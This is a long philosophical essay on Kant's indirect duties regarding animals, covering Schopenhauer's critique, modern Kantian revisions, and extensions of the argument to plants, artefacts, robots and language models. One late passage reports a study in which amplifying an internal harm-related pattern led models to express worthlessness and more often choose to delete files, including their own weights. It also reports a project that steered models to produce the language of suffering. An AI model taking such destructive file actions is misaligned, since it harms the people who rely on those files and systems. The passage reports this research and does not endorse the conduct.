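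Schopenhauer made these remarks harsher when he revised the essay. *Confirmations of the Expounded Basis of Morality*, an online translation of the passage on animals, compares the 1841 and 1881 editions and dates the changes to between 1855 and his death in 1860. In 1841 he had written only that the source "may perhaps" lie in Judaism. The slander about smell must also be a later addition, at least in its present wording, because it mentions chloroform, which doctors did not use as an anaesthetic until 1847.

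The historical claim is also wrong. The Hebrew Bible orders a Sabbath rest for oxen and donkeys and forbids muzzling an ox while it treads grain. Baranzke traces the exclusion of animals to the Greek and Roman Stoics. The Christian bishop Augustine used their argument when he wrote that the cries of dying animals mean nothing to us because animals lack a rational soul. Schopenhauer's argument for compassion does not depend on his claims about Judaism.

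### The wrong reason

Modern critics mostly ignore Schopenhauer's metaphysics but keep his complaint about the phantom. They argue that Kant condemns cruelty for the wrong reason. In their view, a man who sets fire to a cat acts wrongly because of what he does to the cat, and the cat is the one he wrongs. Broadie and Pybus object that Kant gives the maltreatment of animals no moral significance of its own. Cholbi objects that Kant misses the intuitive idea that someone who wrongs an animal breaks a duty he owes to it.

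Schopenhauer's objection differs from the objection that cruelty might not harden people, because it would apply even if cruelty hardened everyone. In that case, a mother who told her son not to burn the cat because doing so would make him unkind to his sister would be telling him the truth, but most people would think she had left out the main reason not to do it.

The critics claim both that the cat's pain makes the act wrong and that the act wrongs the cat. Someone could accept the first claim and still think that only persons can be wronged. Kant's argument in section 16 that only a person's will can bind us counts against the second claim but not the first.

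Schopenhauer supports both claims with examples of remorse. He says that people who have beaten a dog in a bad temper feel the same dissatisfaction with themselves as when they have wronged a person. He also tells of William Harris, a hunter who shot a female elephant in Africa and returned the next morning to find her calf beside the body. The calf came up to the hunters and put its trunk around them. Harris wrote that he felt as if he had committed a murder, and his remorse was about what he had done to the elephant rather than the effect of hunting on his character.

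Kant would say that Harris had mistaken a duty to himself for a duty to the elephant. This could answer the claim that he wronged her, since people can feel indebted where they owe nothing, but it is a less convincing answer to the claim about pain. Even if Harris was wrong about whom he owed a duty to, the calf's distress may still have been a reason not to shoot its mother.

A Kantian can also distinguish the carter's motive from the basis of his duty. Suppose one carter puts down his whip because the horse is in pain, and another because whipping would spoil his character. Schopenhauer would prefer the first carter, as he prefers Titus to Caius. A Kantian can prefer him too, because the sympathy Kant wants to preserve is a feeling for the horse's suffering, and a man who thought only of his own character would hardly have it. But Kant still bases the carter's duty to stop on what whipping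 does to the carter, and the critics reject this explanation.

### Whether Kant singles animals out

Baranzke replies to Schopenhauer that Kant treats sympathy for human beings in the same way, as a feeling we should cultivate because it helps us do our duty. Kant advises us to visit patients in sickrooms, so if the horse is a phantom for practising sympathy, the patient is too.

This answers the charge that Kant makes pity a mere instrument only when it is pity for animals. But unlike the visitor's sympathy for the patient, the carter's sympathy for the horse does not help him fulfil a duty to the one he pities.

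On Baranzke's reading, Kant denies that a patient's pain is itself a reason to help, just as he denies this about a horse's pain. Schopenhauer called Kant's praise of the cold man who helps others only from duty an "apotheosis of lovelessness", and he would probably treat the parallel between patients and horses as a second charge against Kant. The parallel will not reassure someone who thinks that a patient's pain is itself a reason to help.

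### How much room Kant leaves for compassion

The Kant scholar Paul Guyer argued in 2012 that Kant and Schopenhauer are closer than Schopenhauer thought. In Kant's theory, reason moves people only through feeling. In the works of the 1780s this feeling is respect for the moral law, and by 1797 reason also works by cultivating natural dispositions such as sympathy. Schopenhauer bases compassion on the insight that all beings are one, and Guyer regards this insight as an achievement of theoretical reason. Guyer finds Kant's theory more realistic than Schopenhauer's.

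Guyer is right that Schopenhauer's picture of Kant is incomplete. Schopenhauer relies on the example of the cold man in the *Groundwork* and on a remark in the *Critique of Practical Reason* that right-thinking people find feelings of compassion troublesome. He ignores what Kant says about cultivating sympathy in the *Doctrine of Virtue*, although he quotes a passage from a few pages earlier in the same work.

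Guyer's description of Schopenhauer is more doubtful. Schopenhauer says that compassion needs no abstract knowledge, and that a good man of little intelligence shows in his conduct an insight that philosophers reach only by a long detour. This man does not seem to be exercising theoretical reason.

Guyer's argument is about how feeling and reason together motivate people. It corrects the view that Kant had no use for compassion. It does not affect the objection about animals, because a philosopher can think compassion matters a great deal to moral motivation and still say that the carter owes nothing to the horse he pities.

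### Whether compassion is too uneven

Kantians also argue that compassion varies too much to be the basis of duty. Most people pity a seal pup more than a rat, and one whimpering dog more than a thousand hens in a shed they never see. Schopenhauer himself observes that people feel worse about cheating a poor man than a rich one, and that they feel no compassion for a state treasury.

Schopenhauer answers in his chapter on justice that compassion does not have to arise on every occasion, and that it would often come too late if it did. People of good character know what injuries do to their victims, so they form a general rule to harm no one. He compares such principles to a reservoir fed by a spring that does not always flow. A farmer who keeps to this rule will not torment a rat, even if he feels nothing for it.

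A Kantian can then ask why the rule binds the farmer when he feels no compassion. If it binds him because he knows the rat would suffer, his reason comes from the suffering, not from his compassion. This is a serious problem for Schopenhauer's claim that compassion is the sole basis of morality. But it doesn't help Kant, because the reason not to torment the rat is still the rat's suffering.

Kant's own argument about animals can also be accused of unevenness. He condemns cruelty because it dulls sympathy, so he gives the least protection to animals that arouse the least sympathy. For example, boiling a live lobster can't dull a cook's sympathy for lobsters if he never had any.

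Schopenhauer has more difficulty with people who feel no compassion at all. As Welchman explains, Schopenhauer thinks that philosophy can only describe and explain conduct, and that people's characters are inborn and unalterable. He can say that a heartless carter is a bad man, but not that the carter ought to behave differently. Kant can say that a heartless man ought to help other people, but has trouble explaining why the man should spare a horse.

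A modern reconstruction, *Compassió o renúncia?*, combines Kantian ethics with the theory that moral judgement rests on feeling. It attributes to Schopenhauer the idea that living beings have "degrees of inherent value". Such value would give the heartless carter a reason to spare the horse that does not depend on his feelings. But this attribution is hard to reconcile with section 8 of Schopenhauer's essay, where he says that all worth is worth to someone.

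### Suffering as something we must notice

Altman accepts Kant's view that an animal's suffering matters only through its effects on people, but argues that the suffering is still morally *salient*, meaning that a person has to take account of it to judge rightly what to do. Altman holds that we should consider psychological facts when we apply the categorical imperative, Kant's principle that we should act only on maxims we could will as universal laws. The carter, for example, cannot judge his conduct properly if he describes it only as getting a load up a hill and leaves out the horse's pain.

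This invites the objection that the carter could protect his sympathy by not looking. Altman gives three answers to the charge that Kant encourages such wilful ignorance. Two are the same as in the chicken shed case, that the industry harms its workers and that people who ignore suffering there are more likely to ignore it in human beings. The third is that deliberately staying ignorant is unworthy of a being who can decide for himself what to think.

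The appeal to intellectual self-determination is the most interesting of these answers because it does not require evidence that ignorance has bad effects. A shopper who refuses to find out how hens live fails to use his own reason, even if he remains kind to everyone he meets. But he does nothing wrong by not finding out how many bricks are in his shed, so Altman needs to explain why the hens' suffering is different. If he says that suffering matters in itself, he gives up the indirect view, and if he appeals to its effects on people, he again needs evidence of those effects.

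Salience answers the suggestion that a Kantian may overlook the animal in front of him, but not the objection that Kant gives the wrong reason. A shadow on an X-ray is salient to a doctor, but she cares about it only because of what it means for her patient. Altman's carter likewise has to notice the horse's pain because of what it means for himself and other people. Altman contrasts this position with that of Wood and Korsgaard, who reject the indirect view but think Kantian principles can support direct duties to animals.

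## Attempts to owe duties to animals within Kant's ethics

Wood and Korsgaard are among the philosophers who accept most of Kant's moral theory and try to change the part that excludes animals. They disagree about which part that is. Kant assumes that we owe every duty to some person, that only a being with a will like ours can bind us, that all other goods depend on rational nature for their worth, and that animals lack reason. A Kantian can drop one of these assumptions and keep the rest, and what animals gain depends heavily on which one is dropped. One revision would make a pig count as a person, while others give a farmer better reasons to treat the pig well but still imply that he owes the duty to himself.

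### Respecting reason outside persons

In *Kant on duties regarding nonrational nature*, Wood and O'Neill (1998) take opposite sides on the first assumption. Wood rejects the *personification principle*, on which we can respect rational nature only by respecting some person who has it. In Kahn's summary, Wood holds that full respect for reason includes respect for its fragments and precursors in beings that cannot reason. A dog, for example, perceives, remembers and wants things, and human beings could not reason without doing the same. So on this view, someone who torments a dog shows contempt for reason, even though the dog is not a person and the tormentor need not be breaking a duty to anyone in particular.

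Wood's account makes the wrongness of cruelty independent of its effects on character. The nurse who torments frogs acts wrongly even if she is patient with people. Wood can also explain why whipping a horse differs from beating a carpet, since the horse, unlike the carpet, has some of the abilities that make up human reason. The same idea could justify protecting infants and people with severe dementia, even if they cannot reason now.

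Timmermann doubts that animals are connected with reason in the right way. In Kant's view, God or an angel could be rational without hunger, pain or sense organs, so these are conditions under which *human* reason happens to work. It is not clear why we should respect such conditions in a creature that will never reason. The word "fragment" obscures this difficulty. A reader who reveres a lost poem may treasure a torn page because it was once part of the poem. Similarly, a patient with dementia may keep part of a once-rational mind, but a dog's mind was never part of a rational one.

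Timmermann also asks what could motivate us to act on Wood's duty. Kant thinks that we can be obliged to do something only if reason can move us to do it, and that the moral motive is respect for the law of reason. Timmermann argues that if nothing essential links a dog to reason, respect for reason cannot move anyone to care about the dog, so there is no duty. But the motive for adopting a principle can differ from what the principle is about. Timmermann himself notes that Kant's duty to love our neighbours works this way, since we adopt it out of respect for the law and then attend to our neighbours' needs. If reason could give us a law to spare dogs, respect for that law could move us too, so what Wood needs to show is that reason gives us such a law.

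O'Neill keeps the duties indirect and defends Kant's focus on agents. Timmermann reports that she separates two roles of rational beings in Kant's theory, as agents who must obey moral commands and as those affected by one another's actions. O'Neill (1997), in *Environmental Values, Anthropocentrism and Speciesism*, had argued that all ethical reasoning is anthropocentric in one sense, because it is addressed to agents. She thinks that reasoning from agents' obligations gives strong but incomplete reasons to protect individual animals, and can establish many, but not all, of the conclusions that opponents of speciesism want.

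Wood can agree that only agents have duties. An ethics for agents could, for dogs' own sake, forbid agents to hurt them, just as it could forbid agents to lie. So that point doesn't settle the dispute, which is about who or what can be owed duties. O'Neill's position has the advantage of not requiring dogs to have any capacity to reason, but it protects them only as far as our other obligations happen to.

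Wilson (2023), in *Kant, anthropocentrism, and animal welfare*, defends indirect duties with the example of a dairy farmer, arguing that a farmer with Kantian virtue has enough moral incentive to care about the cows' welfare. The example favours Wilson's case because a dairy farmer often handles the same animals every day and has many occasions for sympathy and gratitude, while most people who drink the milk never meet the cows.

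### Giving the animal's pain its own weight

Timmermann also treats the duty as one the agent owes to himself, but he bases it on the animal's own pain. He suggests that we work out how to treat animals by imagining that we will be reduced to our own animal nature and asking what provision we would make for ourselves. This works better than asking what the animal would like, since a dog at the vet's would refuse the injection that will cure it. Someone providing for his own future as an animal would accept the injection and rule out being whipped.

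The carter now has a reason to stop that concerns the horse, and Timmermann does not have to claim that a horse can bind anyone. Timmermann also avoids the motivation problem he raises for Wood, because if the carter owes the duty to himself, respect for the reason in his own person can move him to fulfil it.

The main difficulty is that the carter's duty to himself seems to depend on the wrong it is meant to explain. In *A direct Kantian duty to animals*, Cholbi argues that we misuse our moral agency because we wrong animals, and objects that accounts based on duties to oneself reverse this order. Timmermann escapes part of this objection, since he starts from the horse's pain. But if the pain is already a reason to put down the whip, it is hard to see what the duty to oneself explains beyond whom the carter owes. Timmermann also leaves open whether the state may enforce such a duty.

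Cholbi revises Kant's theory of value instead. Kant divides goods into the good will, which is good unconditionally, and everything else, which is good only in the right relation to a good will. Courage is bad in a murderer, and so is happiness that comes from crime. Cholbi thinks animal welfare fits neither category. A cheetah that hunts and defends its territory is doing well as a cheetah, and no human being's virtue or vice makes this any better or worse. Cholbi compares asking how its welfare depends on a good will to asking whether Paris is north or south of the moon's Sea of Tranquility.

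Cholbi argues for the value of animal welfare by comparing it with human happiness. Kant accepts that happiness is a final good, one we want for its own sake. But he considers it only conditionally good, because pursuing it can corrupt us through envy, greed and the love of power, which arise when people compare themselves with others. An animal without reason cannot be corrupted in this way, so Cholbi concludes that its welfare is an unconditional final good, and therefore an end in itself.

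The resulting duty is imperfect, like the duty to help other people. We must make animal welfare one of our ends, but we need not rescue every mistreated animal or do the most good possible. Unlike our duties to people, this duty permits us to sacrifice one animal for others. Cholbi uses Kant's distinction between *dignity*, which admits of no equivalent, and *price*, which belongs to things that can be replaced. People have dignity, while animal welfare has a price. So we may sterilise cats, put down a suffering horse, or cull predators to keep an ecosystem in balance, though we may not do such things to people for the general good. We may also shoot a bear that is attacking a child if only a bullet will stop it.

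This fits common opinion well and adds the comparison of harm with benefit that Kant's rule on experiments lacks. Carol Hay makes a related proposal in *Kant and Animals* (2020), a collection edited by John Callanan and Lucy Allais. According to Kahn, Hay would supplement Kant's theory with a pluralist account of value, in which rational nature is not the only source of worth.

But Cholbi's argument establishes less than he needs. Many Kantians, including Korsgaard, hold that things have value because rational beings confer it on them. On that view, a good that doesn't depend on our choices would give us a reason only if we happened to care about it. Cholbi answers that some values may come from rational choice and others not. This shows only that his view is possible. He says that he has no positive argument for the duty and can only claim that moral agents must respond appropriately to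 what is good.

Cholbi's duty to promote animal welfare may also not be a duty *to* animals. If we may let one hen suffer because two others will gain more, our duty seems to be to promote welfare in general. Cholbi replies that an outweighed duty to the first hen is still a duty to her, which is true but doesn't settle the question. He adds that we must owe the duty to animals, because nobody else would be wronged if we neglected it. This assumes that every duty is owed to someone, which Wood rejects. If some duties are owed to nobody, the duty to promote animal welfare could be one of them.

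### Counting animals as rational

Kahn keeps Kant's theory unchanged but denies that animals lack reason. His argument combines three similarities between humans and other animals with a warning about bias.

- Humans and many other animals have common ancestors and evolved under similar pressures, such as hunger, predators and competition for mates.
- Many animals have brains like ours, and we don't know which structures are responsible for reason.
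- Animals often behave as we do. Some are subject to the same visual illusions, and some dogs have learned to press buttons that play words such as "more" and "now".
- People profit from believing that animals are not rational, so we should demand especially good evidence before we believe it.

If the argument works, it gives animals a stronger moral standing than any other revision does. Cows, pigs and chickens would be persons, and we would owe them duties in exactly the same sense as we owe duties to each other. Kahn does not extend the argument to insects, whose nervous systems are very different from ours.

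However, Kant's conception of reason is unusually demanding. Korsgaard distinguishes rationality from intelligence. An intelligent animal learns from experience, as when a puppy avoids porcupines after meeting one. A rational animal is also aware of why it is inclined to do something, and can ask whether that is a good reason. Korsgaard grants that some other species might turn out to have this ability, but most of Kahn's behavioural evidence concerns intelligence. For example, a dog that presses the button for "more" shows us what it wants, but not that it can ask whether it ought to have more.

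Kahn relies most directly on experiments in the 1960s by Martin Seligman and Steven Maier. Dogs that had received inescapable electric shocks later failed to escape shocks they could have avoided, while other dogs tried to get away. Human beings show the same *learned helplessness*. Kahn finds it hard to see how a violation of autonomy could have this effect on a being without reason. But a dog could become passive by learning that nothing it does makes a difference, which requires intelligence but not reason. Kahn's warning about bias is fair and gives us grounds to be less confident that animals lack reason, but it isn't evidence that they have it.

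Persons also have duties, so a rational pig would have some too. Kahn accepts this and says that an animal's duties would depend on its nature, so we need not conclude that wolves must stop hunting. The consequences for our own conduct are harder to accept. In *Kant and Animals*, Arthur Ripstein and Sergio Tenenbaum give the example of someone who pulls a thorn from a lion's paw. They argue that doing this to a rational being without consent would be assault, but that a lion can neither give nor refuse consent in the relevant sense. Kahn replies that emergency doctors often treat patients who cannot consent, and that a cat can make it clear when it has had enough stroking.

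The comparison with doctors works for removing the thorn, since a doctor may assume that an unconscious patient would want treatment, but not for neutering a healthy cat. If the cat is a person, neutering it for its owner's convenience is a grave wrong, however kindly the vet does it. Kahn might accept this, but most people who care about animals believe something closer to Cholbi's view, on which a cat has no dignity for the vet to violate.

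### What we value when we value ourselves

Sebo and Korsgaard accept that animals lack reason in Kant's sense but question what follows from it. Sebo (2005), in *A Critique of the Kantian Theory of Indirect Moral Duties to Animals*, argues that if rational nature is the only end in itself, the formula of humanity fails to protect even human beings. On that view, we would have a direct duty not to cut off a man's head, because that destroys his reason, but only an indirect duty not to cut off his arm, because that leaves his reason intact. Surgeons would also have a direct duty not to use an anaesthetic, because it suspends the patient's reason for an hour.

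Sebo calls this result ridiculous and thinks Kantians can avoid it only by admitting that the man's wish to keep his arm and avoid pain deserves respect, even though it comes from his animal nature. On this view, reason is the source of our duties but not their only object. Since animals also want to avoid injury, we have direct duties to them too. Sebo notes that Kant already requires us to promote other people's happiness, which consists largely in satisfying such desires.

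A Kantian can also appeal to consent. In Kant's theory, we fail to respect a person's reason both when we damage his ability to make decisions and when we override them. The patient has agreed to the anaesthetic, whereas the man has not agreed to lose his arm. This explains both cases without mentioning animal nature, and it doesn't extend to a dog, which makes no decisions of the relevant kind. Sebo's argument is stronger in cases where consent is impossible. An infant cannot yet make decisions, and few people would say that hurting him is wrong only because it may interfere with his later decisions.

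Korsgaard reaches a similar conclusion by asking what a person assumes in making any choice. Suppose I decide to have lunch. I treat my lunch as worth having, and I expect others not to stop me without good reason. In Kant's terms, I treat something that is good *for me* as good *absolutely*, as giving everyone a reason. I can't be doing this out of respect for my own rational choice, because I have not made the choice yet. My only basis for choosing lunch is that it would be good for me. So in choosing it I claim importance for myself as a being for whom things can be good or bad. Food, comfort and freedom from pain are good for me because I am an animal, and they are good for other animals too. To be consistent, I must therefore regard every such being as an end in itself.

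Someone could answer that he values animal nature only in beings that also have reason. Korsgaard replies with a question that Allan Gibbard suggested to her. If you were about to lose your reason and had to decide now whether you would be tortured afterwards, would the choice matter to you? Almost everyone would say that it would. The example is close to Timmermann's idea of providing for oneself as an animal, and it has the same gap. It shows that you care what happens to you when you can no longer reason, but a defender of Kant may say that you care because you were once a person, which a horse never was.

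Timmermann objects that Kant had little regard for our animal nature and based moral authority on our identifying with our higher, rational self. This is true of Kant, but Korsgaard knows she is departing from him. The objection would matter more if Kant had a good argument that we value only our rational selves, and he has great difficulty explaining why anyone should then care about eating.

### Whether the animal is the one we owe

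Müller (2022), in *Korsgaard's Duties towards Animals*, accepts this argument for the sake of discussion and asks what it proves. Korsgaard distinguishes two ways of owing someone a duty: we may owe it to the person whose authority helps to make the law, or to someone the law protects. We owe duties to other people in both ways, but to animals only in the second. Müller points out that if a duty protects an animal but gets its authority entirely from the agent, it is what Kant called a duty *with regard to* the animal. So Korsgaard's duties "towards" animals are not owed to animals in Kant's sense.

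Korsgaard comes close to conceding this when she writes that, if we owe a duty to whoever issues the law, it is "above all to ourselves" that we owe animals humane treatment. But she adds that, for Kant, even other people bind me only through my own reason. If my reason also requires me to respect what is good for a horse, the horse can obligate me through its nature, though not through its will.

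This answer reduces the difference between people and horses but does not remove it. Unlike a lender, who can release a borrower from a debt, a horse cannot release anyone from an obligation. Müller is therefore right about the terminology, but he goes too far when he calls the difference between Korsgaard and Kant merely semantic, because she has changed the reason for the duty. Her theory gives a carter without sympathy a clear reason to stop whipping his horse, which Kant's does not. Müller grants that her theory protects far more animals, including those that nobody sees. She can therefore answer the complaint that Kant condemns cruelty for the wrong reason, even if we owe the duty only to ourselves.

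Zhang (2020) proposes roughly this kind of compromise. Zhang thinks that Wood's and O'Neill's sides both wrongly assume that direct and indirect duties exclude each other. Zhang also thinks that Kant's idea of the amphiboly leaves room for a special form of direct duty within his indirect view.

Müller's second objection is about how much our duties to animals matter. Korsgaard wants them to matter as much as our duties to people, but according to Müller she bases them on consistency, since I must value in animals what I value in myself. Consistency usually matters less than what we owe to others. Someone who has decided to grow vegetables should see the project through, but not if a neighbour needs help. The comparison is a little unfair, because a gardener can give up gardening, while in Korsgaard's theory nobody who makes choices can give up valuing himself. Still, she needs a further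 argument that the two kinds of duty matter equally, because a person's claim has an authority that an animal's claim lacks.

We can also apply Müller's test to the other revisions. Suppose we can owe a duty only to a being whose will helps to bind us.

| Revision | Assumption dropped | Reason to spare the animal | Whom we owe by this test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | Respect for reason must be respect for a person | It has fragments of reason | Possibly nobody |
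| Timmermann | Nothing about the animal counts in itself | Its pain | Oneself |
| Cholbi | All other goods depend on a good will | Its welfare | Oneself or nobody |
| Kahn | Animals lack reason | It is a person | The animal |
| Sebo | Only rational nature is an end in itself | Its wish not to be hurt | Oneself |
| Korsgaard | Only rational nature is an end in itself | What is good for it | Oneself |

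Only Kahn's revision passes, and it depends on the least plausible claim about animals. Müller concludes that Kantians should give up the test, a proposal he develops in *Kantianism for Animals*.

Müller argues that Kant's ethics can do without mutual constraint. In the *Doctrine of Virtue*, Kant derives our duties from two ends that everyone must adopt, their own perfection and the happiness of others, rather than from claims that people make on one another. If "others" can include animals, the carter owes it to the horse not to hurt it, just as he owes it to a stranger not to hurt him, and we no longer need a separate kind of duty for animals. Müller admits that such a theory must remain recognisably Kantian and not protect animals by turning Kant's ethics into Peter Singer's. He thinks it would remain Kantian, because it still bases duty on autonomy instead of on a theory about the value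 of pleasure, and still distinguishes duties of love from duties of respect.

Müller's proposal is the most direct way to allow for duties to animals, and it requires no doubtful claims about their minds. But mutual constraint also explains why a lender can waive a debt. If a duty to another being comes entirely from the agent's own reason, it is less obvious why the other person can cancel it. Müller needs to explain why lenders have this power and horses do not, and the simplest explanation would bring back the difference between persons and animals that Kant started from.

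## The same argument applied to plants, artefacts and machines

Just before he condemns cruelty to animals in section 17, Kant says that a human being also violates a duty to himself by wantonly destroying beautiful natural things that have no feelings, such as crystals and plants. Since nobody can be cruel to something without feelings, this duty must protect something other than sympathy.

### Loving something apart from its use

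In the translation that Svoboda quotes, wanton destruction weakens or uproots a disposition to love something "even apart from any intention to use it". Kant says that this disposition is not itself moral but promotes morality, or at least prepares the way for it. He doesn't explain how, but he had written in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (5:267) that the beautiful prepares us to love something without interest, that is, without wanting it for a purpose. Morality requires us to see people as more than means, and Kant presumably thought this would be harder for someone who can see a crystal only as something to sell or break.

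The duty forbids only "wanton" destruction. A hiker who smashes a crystal to hear it shatter violates the duty, but a miner who breaks one to reach ore probably does not.

| What someone mistreats | Disposition at risk | What arouses it |
|---|---|---|
| A crystal or a plant | Love of something apart from its use | Beauty |
| A horse | Sympathy | Pain |
| A lifelike robot | Sympathy | Signs of pain, probably without any pain |

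Kant says that cruelty to animals is "far more intimately" opposed to a person's duty to himself than destroying crystals is. This ranking makes sense if sympathy is closer to morality than a love of beauty is. Sympathy is already about how someone else is faring, whereas a person can love the beauty of wild flowers and still neglect his children.

In Kant's aesthetics, pleasure in beauty comes from the way an object engages our minds when we contemplate it, so we can enjoy a crystal without believing that it has any claim on us. This answers a possible objection that to love a crystal apart from its use is to value it for its own sake, which seems odd if crystals have worth only as means.

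Svoboda builds an environmental ethics on Kant's model but replaces the love of beauty with virtue in general. On this account, anyone who knowingly causes unnecessary harm to an organism erodes a virtue or develops a vice. Harm is unnecessary if it serves a trivial end, or if the agent could achieve the same end by reasonable, less harmful means. Wantonly destroying plants weakens humility, and someone who keeps doing it may become arrogant.

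Svoboda's principle covers more plants than Kant's does. Suppose a developer fells an ancient yew to build a car park that would fit just as well on the bare ground next door. He has a use for the land, so his act may not be wanton in Kant's sense, but the harm is unnecessary in Svoboda's. Svoboda's principle also protects ugly plants, but not crystals, because they are not organisms. Svoboda presents the link between harming plants and losing humility as plausible, not as an empirical finding.

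Environmental philosophers often test such theories with an example that Richard Routley published in 1973, in which the last person on Earth destroys every living thing he can before he dies. He can violate a duty to himself even though he harms nobody else. But most environmental damage isn't wanton. A commuter who drives to work has a serious purpose and may have no reasonable alternative, yet millions of commuters together help to warm the climate. An ethics of individual character offers little guidance about such collective damage, though our duties to the people whom climate change harms may cover it.

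### Why Kant leaves out artefacts

Timmermann finds it puzzling that Kant mentions only products of nature in this passage, not artefacts. A man who burns his own fine old violin for fun wrongs nobody else, but he seems to damage the same disposition as the hiker does, since people can love a violin without intending to play it.

Kant's theory of beauty suggests why he left violins out. In section 42 of the *Critique of the Power of Judgment*, he says that an immediate interest in the beauty of nature is always the mark of a good soul. He does not say this about art, and remarks that connoisseurs are often vain and self-willed. In his view, someone who admires a wild flower is pleased partly because nature produced it. If the admirer discovers that the flower is artificial and was planted to deceive him, his interest disappears at once. Kant also describes innkeepers who hid a boy in the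 bushes to imitate a nightingale, and says that no guest who knows about the boy can bear to listen for long.

This explains the omission but doesn't really justify it. In section 17 Kant values the disposition to love something apart from its use, and people can love a violin or a cathedral in this way just as they can a crystal. The duty should therefore extend to beautiful artefacts, though it would rarely cover a hammer, because few people love hammers except as tools.

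The argument from beauty is hard to extend to machines that imitate living things. If people lose interest in an imitation when they learn what it is, as with the false nightingale, the argument gives no reason to protect it. Writers who apply Kant's model to robots rely on sympathy instead.

### A robot in the dog's place

Kate Darling, a robotics researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, cites Kant's remarks on animals in *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots* (2012). A social robot is a machine designed to interact with people as a companion might, such as the toy dinosaur Pleo, which whimpers when someone holds it up by the tail. Darling argues that people respond to such robots as if they were alive, so abusing them may harden people, and the law could limit this abuse as it limits cruelty to animals. Darling does not claim that the robots feel anything.

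In 2013 Darling and Hannes Gassert let groups of people at a workshop in Geneva play with Pleos, then told them to tie up and destroy the toys. They all refused until the organisers threatened to destroy every robot, and then one man took a hatchet to one of them. The participants could dislike hurting a Pleo without believing that it could suffer.

A robot presumably feels nothing, like the hammer in Broadie and Pybus's comparison, but it can cry out as the horse can. The receptivity Kant describes works before we reflect, so a convincing whimper could be enough to trigger it. Kant's psychology therefore gives Darling's argument some support.

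Kant's account of analogy counts against taking a Pleo robot's whimper as evidence of pain. The inference from behaviour to feeling works only among living beings, and a robot is not alive. So a child who pities a Pleo, unlike the carter who pities his horse, is probably making a mistake.

Fieldhouse's complaint that Kant offers damage control instead of prevention is therefore stronger when applied to robots. We cannot make horses that feel no pain, but a manufacturer can make a robot that does not whimper. If a company designs a toy to whimper and a legislature then forbids people to make it whimper, the legislature is addressing a problem that the company chose to create. Joanna Bryson recommends a similar kind of prevention in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), which argues that we should not build robots to which people will feel obligations.

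Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio also reject the comparison, arguing in *Why Robots Should Not Be Treated Like Animals* (2018) that analogies with animals mislead us about robots' moral status and about how our treatment of robots affects our treatment of people.

In *Should We Treat Teddy Bear 2.0 as a Kantian Dog?* (2021), the philosopher of technology Mark Coeckelbergh applies Kant's example of the old dog to personal robots. He argues that, under certain conditions, robots can have indirect moral standing based on how people, as social, feeling, playing and doubting beings, relate to them. This standing need not depend on the robots' own properties.

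In Kant's example of the old dog, the master's treatment of the dog matters to his character because the dog can suffer and because it has served him for a long time. The second reason is difficult to apply to machines. A robot vacuum cleaner that has worked for ten years has no better claim to a retirement than a spade, since it was never attached to its owner. As far as we know, a companion robot can only act attached, so its owner would be grateful for simulated attachment. He might still do well to part with it gently, especially if he has come to treat it as a friend, but the reason would be his own habits, not anything the robot has done.

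Doubt about whether a machine can suffer may be a better basis for a duty. Someone who torments a machine because he thinks it might be suffering, and enjoys the thought, has the same attitude as the carter, even if the machine feels nothing. In *Why Do Children Abuse Robots?*, Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues (2015) interviewed 23 children who had mistreated a robot in a Japanese shopping centre. Most had either been curious about its reactions or enjoyed abusing it while thinking of it as humanlike, and the second motive should worry a Kantian.

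Language models, which learn to write from large amounts of text, make such doubts harder to dismiss. SmarterArticles' *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude* (2026) describes a study by Valen Tagliabue, Leonard Dung and Cameron Berg of 25 models that anyone can download. They found a pattern of internal activity that responds to harm aimed at the model but not to a user's suffering. When they strengthened this pattern, the models expressed feelings of worthlessness and more often chose to delete files, including their own weights, the numbers that store what they have learned. Strengthening a pattern for fear by the same amount did not lead to those choices.

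A project called the AI Torture Chamber then used the pattern to make models produce the language of suffering. At twice the baseline strength, nearly every output read as suffering. Beyond about six to ten times the baseline, the models stopped producing sentences and repeated themselves. Many people who saw the outputs in September 2026 demanded that the website hosting the project take it down.

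These experiments show that models represent harm to themselves differently from harm to others and that this difference affects their behaviour, but they don't show that the models feel pain. Kant would not have accepted them as evidence of feeling, because he denied that matter can have representations. But a modern user need not share that view, and someone who thinks a model may suffer cannot excuse cruelty to it by pointing out that it might not suffer.

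### Whether the treatment of machines carries over to people

The case for limits on robot abuse holds only if people react to a machine's apparent pain and treat other people worse once they have learned to ignore it. There is good evidence that people react. In *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot* (2013), Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues showed 41 people videos of someone treating a Pleo robot kindly or tormenting it. The torment raised viewers' physiological arousal and made them pity the robot. In the team's later brain-imaging study, the 14 participants reacted more strongly to the mistreatment of a person than to the mistreatment of a robot.

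There is less evidence that habits carry over from machines to people. In *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?*, Alexis Hiniker and colleagues (2021) taught 22 children to say a nonsense word, "bungo", whenever a talking character on a tablet spoke too slowly. When a parent later spoke slowly, about two-thirds of the children used the word, but fewer than a fifth used it with a researcher they hardly knew. Habits can therefore spread from machines to people, but the children seem to have noticed whom they were talking to, and "bungo" was a playful word, not an insult.

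Video games allow a closer test of violence. For *Does Playing Violent Video Games Cause Aggression?* (2019), Simone Kühn and colleagues had 77 adults play the violent game *Grand Theft Auto V*, the peaceful game *The Sims 3*, or no game for two months. They measured aggression and empathy before and after, and found no significant change in the *Grand Theft Auto* players compared with either other group. The groups were so small that the study could have missed a modest effect. Game characters are also meant to be shot, so a player may have less sympathy to overcome than someone who hurts a pleading companion robot.

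Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano (2025) studied ordinary conversation in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned 183 people to chat with a companion chatbot or play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days. On average, the chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. Participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported larger effects on their dealings with family and friends. But the researchers did not control how humanlike the chatbot seemed to each person, and people who wanted more company were more likely to see it as humanlike.

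None of these experiments measured how people treated other people after weeks of tormenting a lifelike machine. So the carry-over Darling fears remains possible but unproven, and the best randomised evidence on simulated violence does not support it.

### When kindness to machines misdirects concern

Kindness to machines could also be bad for people. Bryson argues that by humanising robots we dehumanise real people and spend time and resources on the wrong objects. The earlier case of the lonely man and his cat raised a similar worry, but the cat at least benefits from his attention.

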